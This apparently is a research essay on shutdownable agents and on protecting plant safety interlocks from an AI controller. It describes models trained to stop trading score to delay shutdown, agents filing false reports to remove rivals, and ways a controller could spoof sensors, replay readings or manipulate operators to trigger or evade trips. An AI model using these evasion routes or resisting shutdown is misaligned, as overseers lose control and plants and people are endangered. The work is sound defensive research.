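Thornley's theorem about the discovery of facts assumes that, for any two prospects, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. His own proposal drops this assumption, so an agent can lack a preference without being indifferent. If a short run and a long run each offer three facts, an indifferent agent will prefer the long run once it offers a fourth, but this kind of agent will still have no preference.

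*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run ends when the agent shuts down. An agent counts as preferring an option if it always chooses that option, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random. The target agent picks a length at random, then reliably chooses the best run of that length.

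Usually an agent can only influence how likely each length is. Thornley has proved that, under some further conditions, an agent of this kind adds up its expected scores for the different lengths and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose the tank can trip only at minute ten of the hour:

| | Score if the tank trips | Score if it doesn't | Chance of a trip | Expected score | Sum of the two scores |
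|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the heater alone | −3 | −20 | 2% | −19.66 | −23 |
| Turn up the heater | −4 | −21 | 90% | −5.7 | −25 |

An ordinary controller compares the expected scores and turns up the heater. A controller of Thornley's kind compares the sums and leaves the heater alone, because turning it up loses a point whether or not the tank trips. But if running hot earned an extra point in either case, it would turn up the heater and ignore the higher chance of a trip. Holtman's factory agent had the same weakness.

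To train such agents, the researchers use small grid worlds with coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown. An agent plays the same world many times in a row without remembering its earlier choices. The reward for a coin of value *c* is

*λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1, *i* is the number of the current round, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length.

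If *λ* = 0.9 and the agent can choose either a long run or a short one, four long runs in the first four rounds mean that its fifth-round reward is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81 if it chooses the long run again, and by 0.9^−2 ≈ 1.23 if it switches to the short one. The agent can't alternate because it doesn't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing at random.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this reward on very simple agents in a single grid world (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, 2024). Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grid worlds and tested them on 200 new ones. Their agents collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length than conventionally trained agents did, by 11% or 18% depending on the training algorithm. The researchers suspect that random choices kept the agents from memorising the training worlds.

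*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later post on this work, covers two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, the average probability of choosing the longer of two runs was 99.5% for Qwen and 78.9% for Llama. After training, it was close to 50% for both, and both models nearly always chose the best run of the length they picked.

The researchers then let the models accept a lower score at every run length in exchange for a higher chance of a longer run. Training cut the average probability of accepting from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training, accepting was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models, and afterwards it almost never was. But a plant controller that still sacrificed performance to influence its shutdown 23% of the time would be far from safe.

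These tests measured whether models would delay a shutdown but not whether they would hasten one. After training, Llama tended not to delay shutdown even when delaying would have improved its score at every run length, so it may partly have learned to avoid delays. An agent that tries to get itself stopped might not respond to the training in the same way. Researchers could test this by letting models give up some of their score for a shorter run.

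### What this costs in performance

Thorstad objects that agents of this kind give up too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a delay button and collect one worth 4 in a longer run. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 4, while an agent that chooses the length at random gets 3 on average. If the second coin is worth 100, the ordinary agent gets 100 and the random one averages 51. The gap keeps growing as the second coin becomes more valuable.

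Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to the argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you haven't paid. That argument leaves out the fact that paying makes jail less likely.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley argues that the agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and the team plans to test this, according to the later post. Thorstad's objection is strongest when the agent can control with certainty how long it runs. A plant controller usually can't, so it wouldn't choose at random whether to finish a batch.

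A controller that ignores the chance of a trip would still neglect some useful work. Suppose it loses a point for cleaning a sensor, whether or not the tank trips, and cleaning reduces needless trips from 10% of shifts to 1%. It won't clean the sensor, because it doesn't count the avoided trips as a benefit. Thorstad argues that whether a loss like this is worth accepting depends on how likely the dangerous behaviour is. If a controller's needless trips mostly cost money, the owner should probably try cheaper remedies first.

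### Obeying every stop

Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control*, set conditions on an agent's behaviour, whatever its motives. They call an agent shutdown instructable if:

- it always shuts down when a human tells it to;
- it ensures that the human asks for a stop whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping;
- stopping it never leaves the human worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

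They proved that such an agent never leaves the human below the baseline on average. But the conditions allow the human to ask for more stops than necessary. Suppose the tank's controller sends so many worrying messages about the north flange that the operator orders a stop on every shift. The controller obeys each time, and the operator never misses a necessary stop. If the owner breaks even on a stopped tank, the controller meets all three conditions without producing anything.

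Carey and Everitt were mainly concerned with agents that use threats or deception to avoid shutdown. They acknowledge that their definition permits other manipulation if the agent does enough good to compensate. For example, the agent could manipulate a person into being vigilant, or cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. To rule out induced trips, the definition would also need to limit how many needless stops the agent causes.

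### Rules for what happens after a trip

An owner can change what an agent gains from a trip even without being able to change its goals. Three rules would remove several of the gains described earlier. The argument for them is based on the agent's incentives rather than on experiments.

The most useful design is probably one in which a trip never cancels the task. When the tank restarts, the controller resumes the same shift with the same difficulties. It can still lose the points it was trying to protect, so causing a trip gains it nothing and loses it the extra point for turning up the heater. This has much the same effect as utility indifference but avoids the problem with the coin, because a controller that trips the tank on a hard shift still has to finish that shift.

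An impatient controller may still gain from a long stop, because the points it loses after the restart matter less to it now.

After an honest trip, the same rule could send an agent back to a task it can't do safely, such as the impossible ones in the Hugging Face incident. So someone other than the agent needs to be able to cancel a task after checking that it is broken.

Another rule is that a trip never gives the agent a fresh start. Its record of violations, warnings and spending carries over, so an agent with two violations can't clear them by forcing a restart. The drawback is that a clean restart is sometimes the best fix for a genuine fault, such as corrupted memory. The owner can reduce this problem by storing the record separately and erasing only the agent's working memory.

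The owner can also keep monitoring at least as strict after a trip as before it. If the interlock stays on, the controller that needlessly tripped it three times to get it bypassed loses 15 points instead of gaining 25. If a trip hands the agent's work to a weaker model, a model at least as capable as the agent should still review what the agent did before the trip.

However, if a sensor really is faulty, this rule keeps the tank off until somebody repairs the sensor. If that doubles the cost of a needless trip, the interlock in the earlier example breaks even at two and a half needless trips a year instead of five. Owners could therefore become more inclined to break the rule.

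These rules don't stop an agent from using a trip as leverage or from handing a decision to a human to avoid blame. If the controller trips the tank whenever the supervisor refuses to raise the pressure limit, the supervisor has to keep refusing.

An owner can discourage an agent from shifting blame by penalizing it whenever the final decision is wrong, even if a human reviewer made that decision. If an agent loses 10 points for its own wrong decisions and 1 point for escalating, then when it is 80% sure, it loses an average of 2 points by deciding and 1 by escalating, even if the reviewer is right only 60% of the time. If it also loses 10 points when the reviewer is wrong, it loses an average of 1 + 4 = 5 points by escalating, so it decides for itself. With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, it loses an average of 1.5 points by escalating, so it still asks for help. An honest agent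 would sometimes lose points for a reviewer's mistake, but it would have a reason to escalate when the reviewer was likely to do better.

### False reports against rivals

Owners could also punish false alarms directly. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in simulations where AI agents could report one another for breaking rules. Some agents raised false alarms because they gained from what followed, as with an induced trip, although they used the safeguard against rivals instead of on themselves.

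In three separate simulations, agents marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbots, and fished in a shared lake. Half of the agents were well behaved and half were bad. The researchers made some bad agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the simulations. They made others with instructions that ranged from winning at all costs to deliberately abusing the reporting system.

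At first, the platform removed every agent that another agent reported. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, bad agents trained on unrelated data filed many false reports, and the platform removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Some of the bad agents wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to eliminate competitors, although nobody had trained them to do so.

In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also self-interest, because a rival that takes too many fish hurts everyone who shares the lake. But bad agents instructed to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most of the agents in the simulation were gone within three rounds.

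The researchers then had a small language model check each report before the platform removed anyone. This helped in all 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent, but false reporters could keep trying without penalty. A stricter version, called Backfire, removed the reporter whenever the check rejected a report, whether the report was an honest mistake or deliberate abuse.

Their other approach gave each agent a reliability score. If the check has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *w*, its score is

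(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *w*).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the agent it accuses, and the platform checks the accusation when the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, while an unreliable agent has to file several reports or have other agents report the same target.

An agent could still protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones. To prevent this, the researchers made each successive false report count for more. With a penalty factor of 3, the first counts as 3 false reports, the second as 6 and the third as 9. An agent with four confirmed and four rejected reports has a score of 6/11, or about 0.55, under the simpler formula. With escalating penalties, its score is 6/37, or about 0.16.

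The table compares how well each method removed rule-breakers without removing well-behaved agents. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher is better. The first three columns are for bad agents trained on unrelated data, and the last is for bad agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system.

| Method | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Chatbots, told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
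| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| Reliability scores | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| Reliability scores with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

Reliability scores with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Backfire did very well when bad agents filed false reports constantly, because the reports got them removed, but it did worse than chance in one of the subtler cases. An owner who doesn't know what kind of agent to expect would do better with escalating penalties. In 8 of the 12 combinations, they also needed less checking than the method that checked every report.

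### Would penalties deter honest alarms?

Even the escalating penalties are hard on an honest agent that makes a mistake. With a penalty factor of 3, one rejected report cuts a new agent's score from 2/3 to 1/3, and it then needs six confirmed reports to get back to 2/3, compared with two under the simpler formula. After two rejected reports, its score is 1/6, so it would have to report the same danger four times to trigger a check by itself.

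That may be acceptable on a marketing platform, but not if the agent is warning about a leaking weld. An owner who uses reliability scores with a safety interlock should honour every trip immediately, then use the score to decide how closely to investigate it and whether the agent should stay in charge.

Ye and Steinhardt mainly measured which agents the platform removed. An honest agent that kept quiet for fear of a penalty would affect this measure only if a rule-breaker stayed as a result. Their results therefore don't establish how much penalties discourage honest reports.

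A simple calculation suggests that the effect could be large. Suppose stopping the tank costs €20,000 and missing a real danger costs €5 million. The owner then wants a stop whenever the chance of danger is above 0.4%. If the controller loses 5 points for a needless trip and gains 5 for a justified one, it will trip the tank only when danger is more likely than not. For the controller to trip at 0.4%, a justified trip would have to earn it about 1,245 points.

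With a reward that large, the controller would have a strong reason to overheat the tank and then trip the interlock. The owner could instead deduct 1,245 points whenever the controller fails to report a real danger. This sets the same threshold without rewarding the controller for creating a danger. But the controller would have a strong reason to hide any danger it had missed, so the owner would need evidence protected from tampering by the controller.

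## Which designs remove the means to trigger a trip?

Penalties and corrected rewards work only if the owner can shape what the controller prefers, which is hard when somebody else trained the model. The owner can instead restrict what the controller can reach. To trip the interlock, the controller has to heat the tank past 10 bar, change what the interlock reads, or persuade the operator to press the button. Each method needs a different kind of access, so no single restriction blocks all three.

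### Keeping the controller out of the interlock

The first edition of IEC 61511, an international standard for safety interlocks in process plants, required owners to keep the ordinary control system separate enough that it can't compromise the safety system, unless the control system also meets the safety standard (IEC, 2003). The two systems may exchange operating information, and they may share a device if a failure of the control system wouldn't compromise the safety functions. In *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity*, HSE asks for independence wherever reasonably practicable, even for interlocks with a low or undefined safety rating.

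These rules mainly guard against an interlock that fails to trip. IEC considers independence adequate if neither a failure in the non-safety functions nor programming access to them can cause a "dangerous failure" of the interlock. A needless trip isn't a dangerous failure, so a plant could meet the independence rule and still let its control system trip the interlock at any time. Owners do also have to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips.

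This could happen in a batch plant. IEC allows a safety system to use different trip limits for different recipes, and staff may choose the recipe through the operator interface. Suppose the tank also makes a second product, with a trip limit of 5.5 bar. A controller that is running the tank at 6 bar and can select the recipe could trip the tank at once by switching to the second product, even though the pressure was normal for the first product and the sensor reading was correct.

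Plants have also become less separated over time. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes four arrangements:

- air-gapped, with separate equipment, networks and programming tools;
- interfaced, which adds a simple data link;
- integrated, with separate logic units on a common network and sometimes a shared engineering workstation;
- common, where control and safety functions run in the same logic unit.

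The Association calls the air gap a legacy concept and says integrated systems are increasingly common, although cybersecurity risks grow with integration. A shared workstation normally has access protection to prevent accidental changes to the safety program. This protection helps little if engineers have given an AI agent an account on the workstation so that it can write control code. The attackers at Petro Rabigh reached the safety controllers through an engineering workstation.

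To stop the tank's controller from firing the trip through software, the owner would have to deny it write access to:

- the trip sensor's settings, and the messages between the sensor and the logic unit;
- the trip limit, the voting rule and anything that selects them, such as the recipe;
- bypasses, and the function that lets staff type in a value in place of a reading;
- the reset, the logs and the clock that timestamps them.

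IEC's first edition covers part of this list. It requires smart sensors to be write-protected against inadvertent remote changes unless a safety review allows otherwise, and says the control system should be able to write only to selected variables in the safety system. It also rules out artificial intelligence in some programmable logic units that plants choose for their past record, but this doesn't restrict an AI that runs the process from the control system. O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511* reports that the 2016 edition added a clause on security vulnerabilities. IEC (2026) still lists that edition as current, with a 2017 amendment.

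Permissions alone may not be enough, because an agent that can't change the sensor's range might still write a work order asking a technician to do it. The owner would also need a rule requiring independent review of any interlock change the agent requests.

A software agent is easy to separate from some interlock triggers and nearly impossible to separate from others. A company can put the shutdown script and the violation counter where the agent has no permission to write, but it can't stop the agent from writing the text that an output classifier checks. Escalation rules fall in between. Instead of asking the agent for its chance of success, the company could have another program estimate it from the agent's record on similar tasks. This would work poorly for unfamiliar tasks, where escalation matters most.

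### Checking what the sensors report

Owners can also check readings against each other, in case the separation fails. HSE recommends diverse technology to prevent several devices from failing in the same way. On the tank, the owner could add a temperature sensor from another manufacturer, with its own wiring and no remote settings.

A physical model then relates pressure to temperature. In a tank that holds only water and steam, 6 bar corresponds to about 159°C and 10.2 bar to about 181°C. A reading of 10.2 bar at 159°C would mean that a sensor was wrong or that some other gas had got into the tank. If gas had got in, the high pressure would be real, and a logic unit that ignored it because the temperature looked normal would leave the tank unprotected.

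The safest use of such a check is therefore to let the trip go ahead and investigate the mismatch afterwards. The controller can still cause a stop, but the supervisor learns within minutes that the reading was probably false.

An agent that can change several measurements may also make them agree with each other, as Mishchenko and colleagues did with current and voltage in their power-line test. They suggest, but did not test, having the relay's own logic compare the network data with a trusted independent channel. For the tank, that channel could be a simple pressure switch wired directly to the logic unit.

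Authentication detects messages altered between the sensor and the logic unit. The sensor computes a code from each reading, a counter and a secret key, and the logic unit rejects any message whose code doesn't match. The counter stops an agent from recording a genuine overpressure reading and resending it later. Computing and checking the codes can take too long, since the 4,000 measurements a second in the power-line test leave only 250 microseconds for each.

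A valid authentication code shows only that the message came from the sensor unchanged. If the controller has altered the sensor's scale, or pressurised the short pipe leading to it, the sensor will send the false value with a valid code.

### A hidden test signal

In 2009 the control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to check that a plant's sensor readings are current. The control system adds small random changes, called a physical watermark, to its commands and records them. A working sensor should show the effects of these changes, while a recording of earlier readings will show the effects of different ones.

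Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, set out the test mathematically. For a single sensor, let *y* be the reading's distance from its usual average and *φ* the effect that the test signal should be having. Let *W* be the variance of ordinary noise and *U* the variance of the test signal's effect. (Variance is the average squared deviation.) A live reading is then normally distributed around *φ* with variance *W*. A replayed one is distributed around 0 with variance *U* + *W*, since its fluctuations have nothing to do with the current signal. The detector raises an alarm when

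(*y* − *φ*)²/*W* − *y*²/(*U* + *W*) ≥ *η*,

where the operator chooses the threshold *η*.

Suppose the tank's noise and test signal each have a typical size of 0.1 bar, so *W* = *U* = 0.01. When the test signal should be raising the pressure by 0.1 bar, a live sensor might read 0.08 bar above average. The formula gives 0.04 − 0.32 = −0.28. A replayed reading of 0.12 bar below average gives 4.84 − 0.72 = 4.12. With *η* = 2, only the replayed reading raises an alarm.

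A stronger signal makes detection faster but control worse. Liu and colleagues measure the average evidence in one replayed reading as

*U*/*W* − ½ log(1 + *U*/*W*),

which is about 0.65 in this example. If successive readings are independent, it takes about 11 of them to make a replay 1,000 times more likely than a live signal. Halving the signal to 0.05 bar cuts the evidence per reading to about 0.14, so the same confidence takes about 50 readings. In their model, the extra control cost is proportional to the variance of the signal, so the smaller signal costs a quarter as much.

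Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, likewise describe giving up some control performance to make detection more likely. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) reduce this loss by limiting how often the plant adds the signal, based on the estimated probability that an attack is under way.

All this assumes that the attacker doesn't know the signal. *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) proved that an attacker who can work out the signal exactly can replay readings without being caught by the original detector. In the usual design, the attacker is an outsider, so the controller adds the signal itself. If the controller is the suspect, a separate device has to change the heater's power after the controller gives its command, and the controller must not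 see what was added.

Even that may not hide the signal for long. The controller needs its own pressure sensor to run the tank. If this sensor is precise enough to show the test signal's effect, the controller could copy the effect into a false reading.

The test signal is good at exposing a recording, but much less useful against a live sensor with the wrong settings. If the controller shifts the trip sensor's zero by 4.2 bar, the reading rises from 6 to 10.2 bar, but the small fluctuations still match. The detector would raise an alarm at the jump, but it would do the same if the pressure had really risen for a reason outside its model.

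### How many false sensors an estimate can survive

A plant can estimate its actual condition from all its sensors together, rather than only checking them in pairs. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved how many false sensors such an estimate can tolerate. They assume that the plant follows a known linear model and that the attacker controls a fixed set of sensors and can make them report anything.

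No method can correct *p*/2 or more false sensors out of *p*. In almost all linear systems, the plant can correct the largest number below that limit, which is *p*/2 − 1 rounded up. Such a plant can tolerate one false sensor out of three, two out of five, and three out of seven. Adding a fourth sensor to three doesn't let it tolerate a second false one, because two false sensors could report one condition while the two accurate ones report another.

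In general, correcting *q* false sensors requires that any two different plant states produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors at some point during the measurements. If they differed on only 2*q*, an attacker could falsify *q* of them, and the data would fit both states equally well.

So counting a plant's sensors can overstate how many false ones the estimate can tolerate. Suppose the tank has two pressure sensors, one temperature sensor and two level sensors, and overheating barely affects the level. Only three of the five would distinguish a hot tank from a normal one, so the estimate can tolerate one false sensor instead of two.

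Voting among identical sensors has the same majority limit if the owner wants equal protection against false trips and hidden dangers. An estimate can combine sensors that measure different things, which makes it harder to falsify them all with one method. But finding the best estimate can require an impractical amount of computing. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method, which may correct fewer false sensors.

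They also show that a suitable control law can bring many plants up to the limit. That is less useful here because the suspected agent supplies the control law. The estimate also requires data on what the heater and valves are doing, which the owner should measure at the equipment rather than rely on the controller's reports.

Like voting, an estimate doesn't help if the controller really overheats the tank.

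### Lessons from machine guards

Designers of factory machines have long dealt with people who defeat interlocks. Many guards have a switch on the frame and a matching part, called an actuator, on the door. IFA's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) includes a photograph of a door switch that someone had defeated with a substitute actuator. A coded switch works only with an actuator that has the right code, so a spare from the storeroom can't make an open door register as closed. Authenticated sensor messages apply the same idea to data.

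ISO 14119 is the international standard for these devices. The 2024 edition includes guidance on minimising the possibility of foreseeable defeat (ISO, 2024). An earlier draft has a clause on reducing the motivation to defeat them, followed by additional measures such as key coding and controls on copying keys (ISO, 2021). The final draft also includes detailed requirements for trapped-key interlocks. With these, a worker can typically remove a key only when the machine is off, and needs that key to open the guard.

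An owner could use a trapped key for the tank's reset. The logic unit would release the restart code only after saving the record of the trip somewhere the controller can't write to. The controller could still cause a trip, but it couldn't erase the evidence with a quick restart.

The standard's treatment of motivation may be even more useful. *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices* (Tomei, 2012) describes how a designer can assess it. The designer lists every activity on the machine, divides each into tasks and identifies the tasks that need a safeguard. For each of these, the designer scores eleven possible gains from defeating the safeguard, such as faster work, better visibility or fewer interruptions. A high score for any one gain calls for a change, and a high total made up of small gains can too. According to DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, companies must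 treat a machine as unsafe and may not operate it if the incentive to defeat its safeguards is high.

The tank's owner could do the same for trips. By giving up one point, the controller can make a trip 88 percentage points more likely. This gains it 3.4 points on average on an easy shift, where its expected loss is 5 points, and 29.8 on a hard shift, where its expected loss is 35. The owner could then put a person in charge of the heater during hard shifts, or change how those shifts are scored. The assessment shows the owner where removing the means to trigger a trip matters most, but it doesn't remove them.

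### Tests, overrides and resets

Some machines won't start until the operator opens and closes the guard to prove that the switch still works. The tank's staff could similarly apply a known pressure to the trip sensor before each restart. This would reveal a shifted zero, unless the controller had changed it back after the trip. The test therefore works best with a record of every change to the sensor's settings.

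IEC's first edition strictly limits forcing, which means making the logic unit use a typed-in value instead of a sensor's reading. Staff may not use it in operating procedures. During maintenance with the interlock in service, they may use it only with access controls and extra procedures, and the system has to announce it or sound an alarm where appropriate. An agent with permission to force values wouldn't need to attack a sensor, because it could enter a reading of 10.2 bar.

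Bypasses must be protected by a key or password, and the operator must be notified of them through an alarm, a procedure or both. Control Global's *IEC 61511 second edition updates* reports that the second edition of IEC 61511 added specific requirements for managing bypasses. The second edition also requires compensating measures whenever a safety function is out of service, according to Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*. For the tank, a person might watch an independent gauge until the interlock is back in service.

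Overrides should also expire automatically. An agent trying to operate without the interlock has much less opportunity to do so if a bypass ends after four hours than if it lasts until someone remembers to remove it.

A time limit on repairs can give an agent a way to cause a stop. Under IEC's first edition, a plant with a spare sensor may keep running while staff repair a faulty one. If the repair takes longer than the safety calculation assumed, the plant must take a specified action to reach or maintain a safe state, which may be a shutdown. The alarm that tells staff to arrange the repair may belong to the ordinary control system, and a controller able to silence it could let the time run out. IEC requires regular testing of the alarm, but the tests might not catch a controller that silences it only when there is a fault. The owner would do better to send this alarm through the safety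 system.

IEC also requires the plant to stay in its safe state after a trip until someone starts a reset, unless otherwise stated in the specification. This latching doesn't prevent the first trip, but it limits how often an agent can repeat it. A controller that could falsify three readings in three seconds would get only one trip each time the supervisor turned the key. But a manual reset usually makes the stop longer, which is a drawback when the agent's goal is a long stop.

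### Recording what happened first

One trip can set off dozens of alarms, because stopping the heater and closing the feed valve cause low temperatures and low flows elsewhere. A first-out indicator records which signal came first. A sequence-of-events recorder records the precise time of every signal and command.

| How the controller caused the trip | First-out signal | What else the record would contain |
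|---|---|---|
| Overheated the tank | High pressure | Heater turned up and vent shut; all pressure sensors rise together |
| Altered the trip sensor | High pressure | A change of settings; the other pressure sensor stays at 6 bar |
| Persuaded the operator | Emergency button | Warnings from the controller; every sensor normal |

The record identifies the method more easily than the motive, since an accidental overshoot would leave nearly the same entries.

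The recorded order of events also depends on the clocks. Mishchenko and colleagues note that substation devices use a shared time signal to put events in order, and that an attacker can shift that signal. If the tank's controller could shift it, the controller might make its change to the sensor appear to come after the trip, as if it were part of a repair. The recorder needs a separate clock and should log commands where they reach the heater and valves.

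Under IEC's first edition, plants should monitor the causes of both false trips and genuine demands, and review changes to the control system that could affect how often the safety system has to act. Replacing a conventional controller with an AI agent is clearly such a change. Updating the agent's model probably is too, even if the heater, the valves and the program's interface stay the same.

### What the operator sees

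None of these measures stops the controller from persuading the operator to press the stop button. The button can't be removed, because IEC normally requires a manual way to stop the plant that doesn't depend on the logic unit. Making the operator wait for a second opinion would prevent some needless stops but could delay a necessary one.

The owner can control the information the operator acts on. A display connected directly to the safety sensors would show 6 bar next to the controller's warning about the north flange. The owner could also restrict the controller's warnings to a measurement, its limit and the time, so that it couldn't include a selective history of leaks. But a capable controller may notice a dangerous pattern that it can't report in this form. As a compromise, the owner could let the controller write freely to an engineer who can investigate but has no stop button, while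 the operator gets only the fixed warnings.

### Limiting the heater

The controller needs the heater to do its job, so separation can't remove this means of triggering a trip. The owner has to limit what the heater and valves can do, whatever the controller commands.

Capping the heater's power isn't enough if the controller can shut the vent completely, because even a small heater may eventually push the pressure past 10 bar. The owner could also fit a mechanical stop that keeps the vent from closing fully. Suppose the remaining opening carries away 40 kilowatts of heat at 6 bar. The flow of vapour through it is roughly proportional to the pressure, so at 9 bar it carries away about 60 kilowatts. A heater capped at 60 kilowatts then can't hold the tank above about 9 bar, provided the feed pump can't raise the pressure on its own.

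These limits make ordinary work slower and more wasteful. If warming the tank from cold takes 120 kilowatt-hours, a 100-kilowatt heater needs 72 minutes and a capped one needs two hours, ignoring heat losses. With 50 starts a year, the plant loses 40 hours. At €1,000 an hour, this costs €40,000, as much as two needless trips at €20,000 each. The vent also releases vapour the owner might have wanted to keep, and the controller has less power in reserve when cold liquid enters the tank.

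The supervisor could lift the cap during start-up, but the controller would then have full heater power for about 60 hours a year and might use that time to overheat the tank.

Limits on the controller should apply only to actions that raise the pressure. It should always be able to turn the heater down and open the vent, so that it can respond to a real problem. But if the tank also has a low-pressure trip, the controller could set it off by lowering the pressure too far.

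A limiter that acts before the trip interferes less with normal work. It is a separate device with its own sensor that cuts the heater's power at, say, 8 bar and restores it once the pressure falls. If the controller turns the heater up, the pressure rises no higher than 8 bar. The tank keeps running and the controller keeps losing points for being out of range, so it gains nothing. If the limiter instead ended the shift or handed control to an operator, the controller could deliberately trigger the limiter instead of the trip.

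How well this works depends on how reliable the limiter is. Without the limiter, turning up the heater raised the chance of a trip by 88 percentage points and gave the controller a net gain of 16.6 points. If the limiter fails one time in ten, the chance rises by only 8.8 percentage points and the net gain falls to 0.088 × 20 − 1 = 0.76 points, which is still a slight incentive to turn up the heater. If the limiter fails one time in a hundred, turning up the heater loses the controller 0.82 points on average, so the controller does not turn it up.

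The limiter also has to be something the controller can't change or remove. Control Global reports that the second edition lets an owner assume the ordinary control system reduces a risk by a factor of at most 100. That allowance makes sense for accidental faults, but an AI that can rewrite a limit inside the control system can remove it before turning up the heater, so the owner shouldn't count such a limit as any protection against that AI.

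For software agents, a filter that blocks one harmful output and lets the task continue serves the same purpose as the limiter. The agent can still write the forbidden text, but this no longer ends the run. If repeated blocks trigger a shutdown, though, the agent can end the run by writing it repeatedly.

The following table compares the defences on the tank.

| Defence | Creating the danger | Falsifying the reading | Persuading the operator |
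|---|---|---|---|
| No write access to the interlock | No effect | Blocks most routes through software | No effect |
| Diverse sensors and a physical model | No effect | Expose readings that don't fit together | Help if the operator can see them |
| Authenticated messages | No effect | Block changes made after the sensor | No effect |
| Hidden test signal | No effect | Exposes recordings, but not a shifted zero | No effect |
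| Estimate from many sensors | No effect | Works if fewer than half of the relevant sensors are false | Helps if the operator can see it |
| Test of the sensor before restart | No effect | Finds altered settings that are still in place | No effect |
| Locked, logged and time-limited overrides | No effect | Block typed-in values | No effect |
| Latching with manual reset | Limits repetition | Limits repetition | Limits repetition |
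| Protected event records | Reveal the method afterwards | Reveal the method afterwards | Reveal the method afterwards |
| Independent display and fixed warnings | No effect | No effect | Make it harder |
| Limits on the heater and vent | Block it if they cover every combination of commands | No effect | No effect |
| Earlier limiter outside the controller's reach | Blocks it unless the limiter fails | No effect | No effect |
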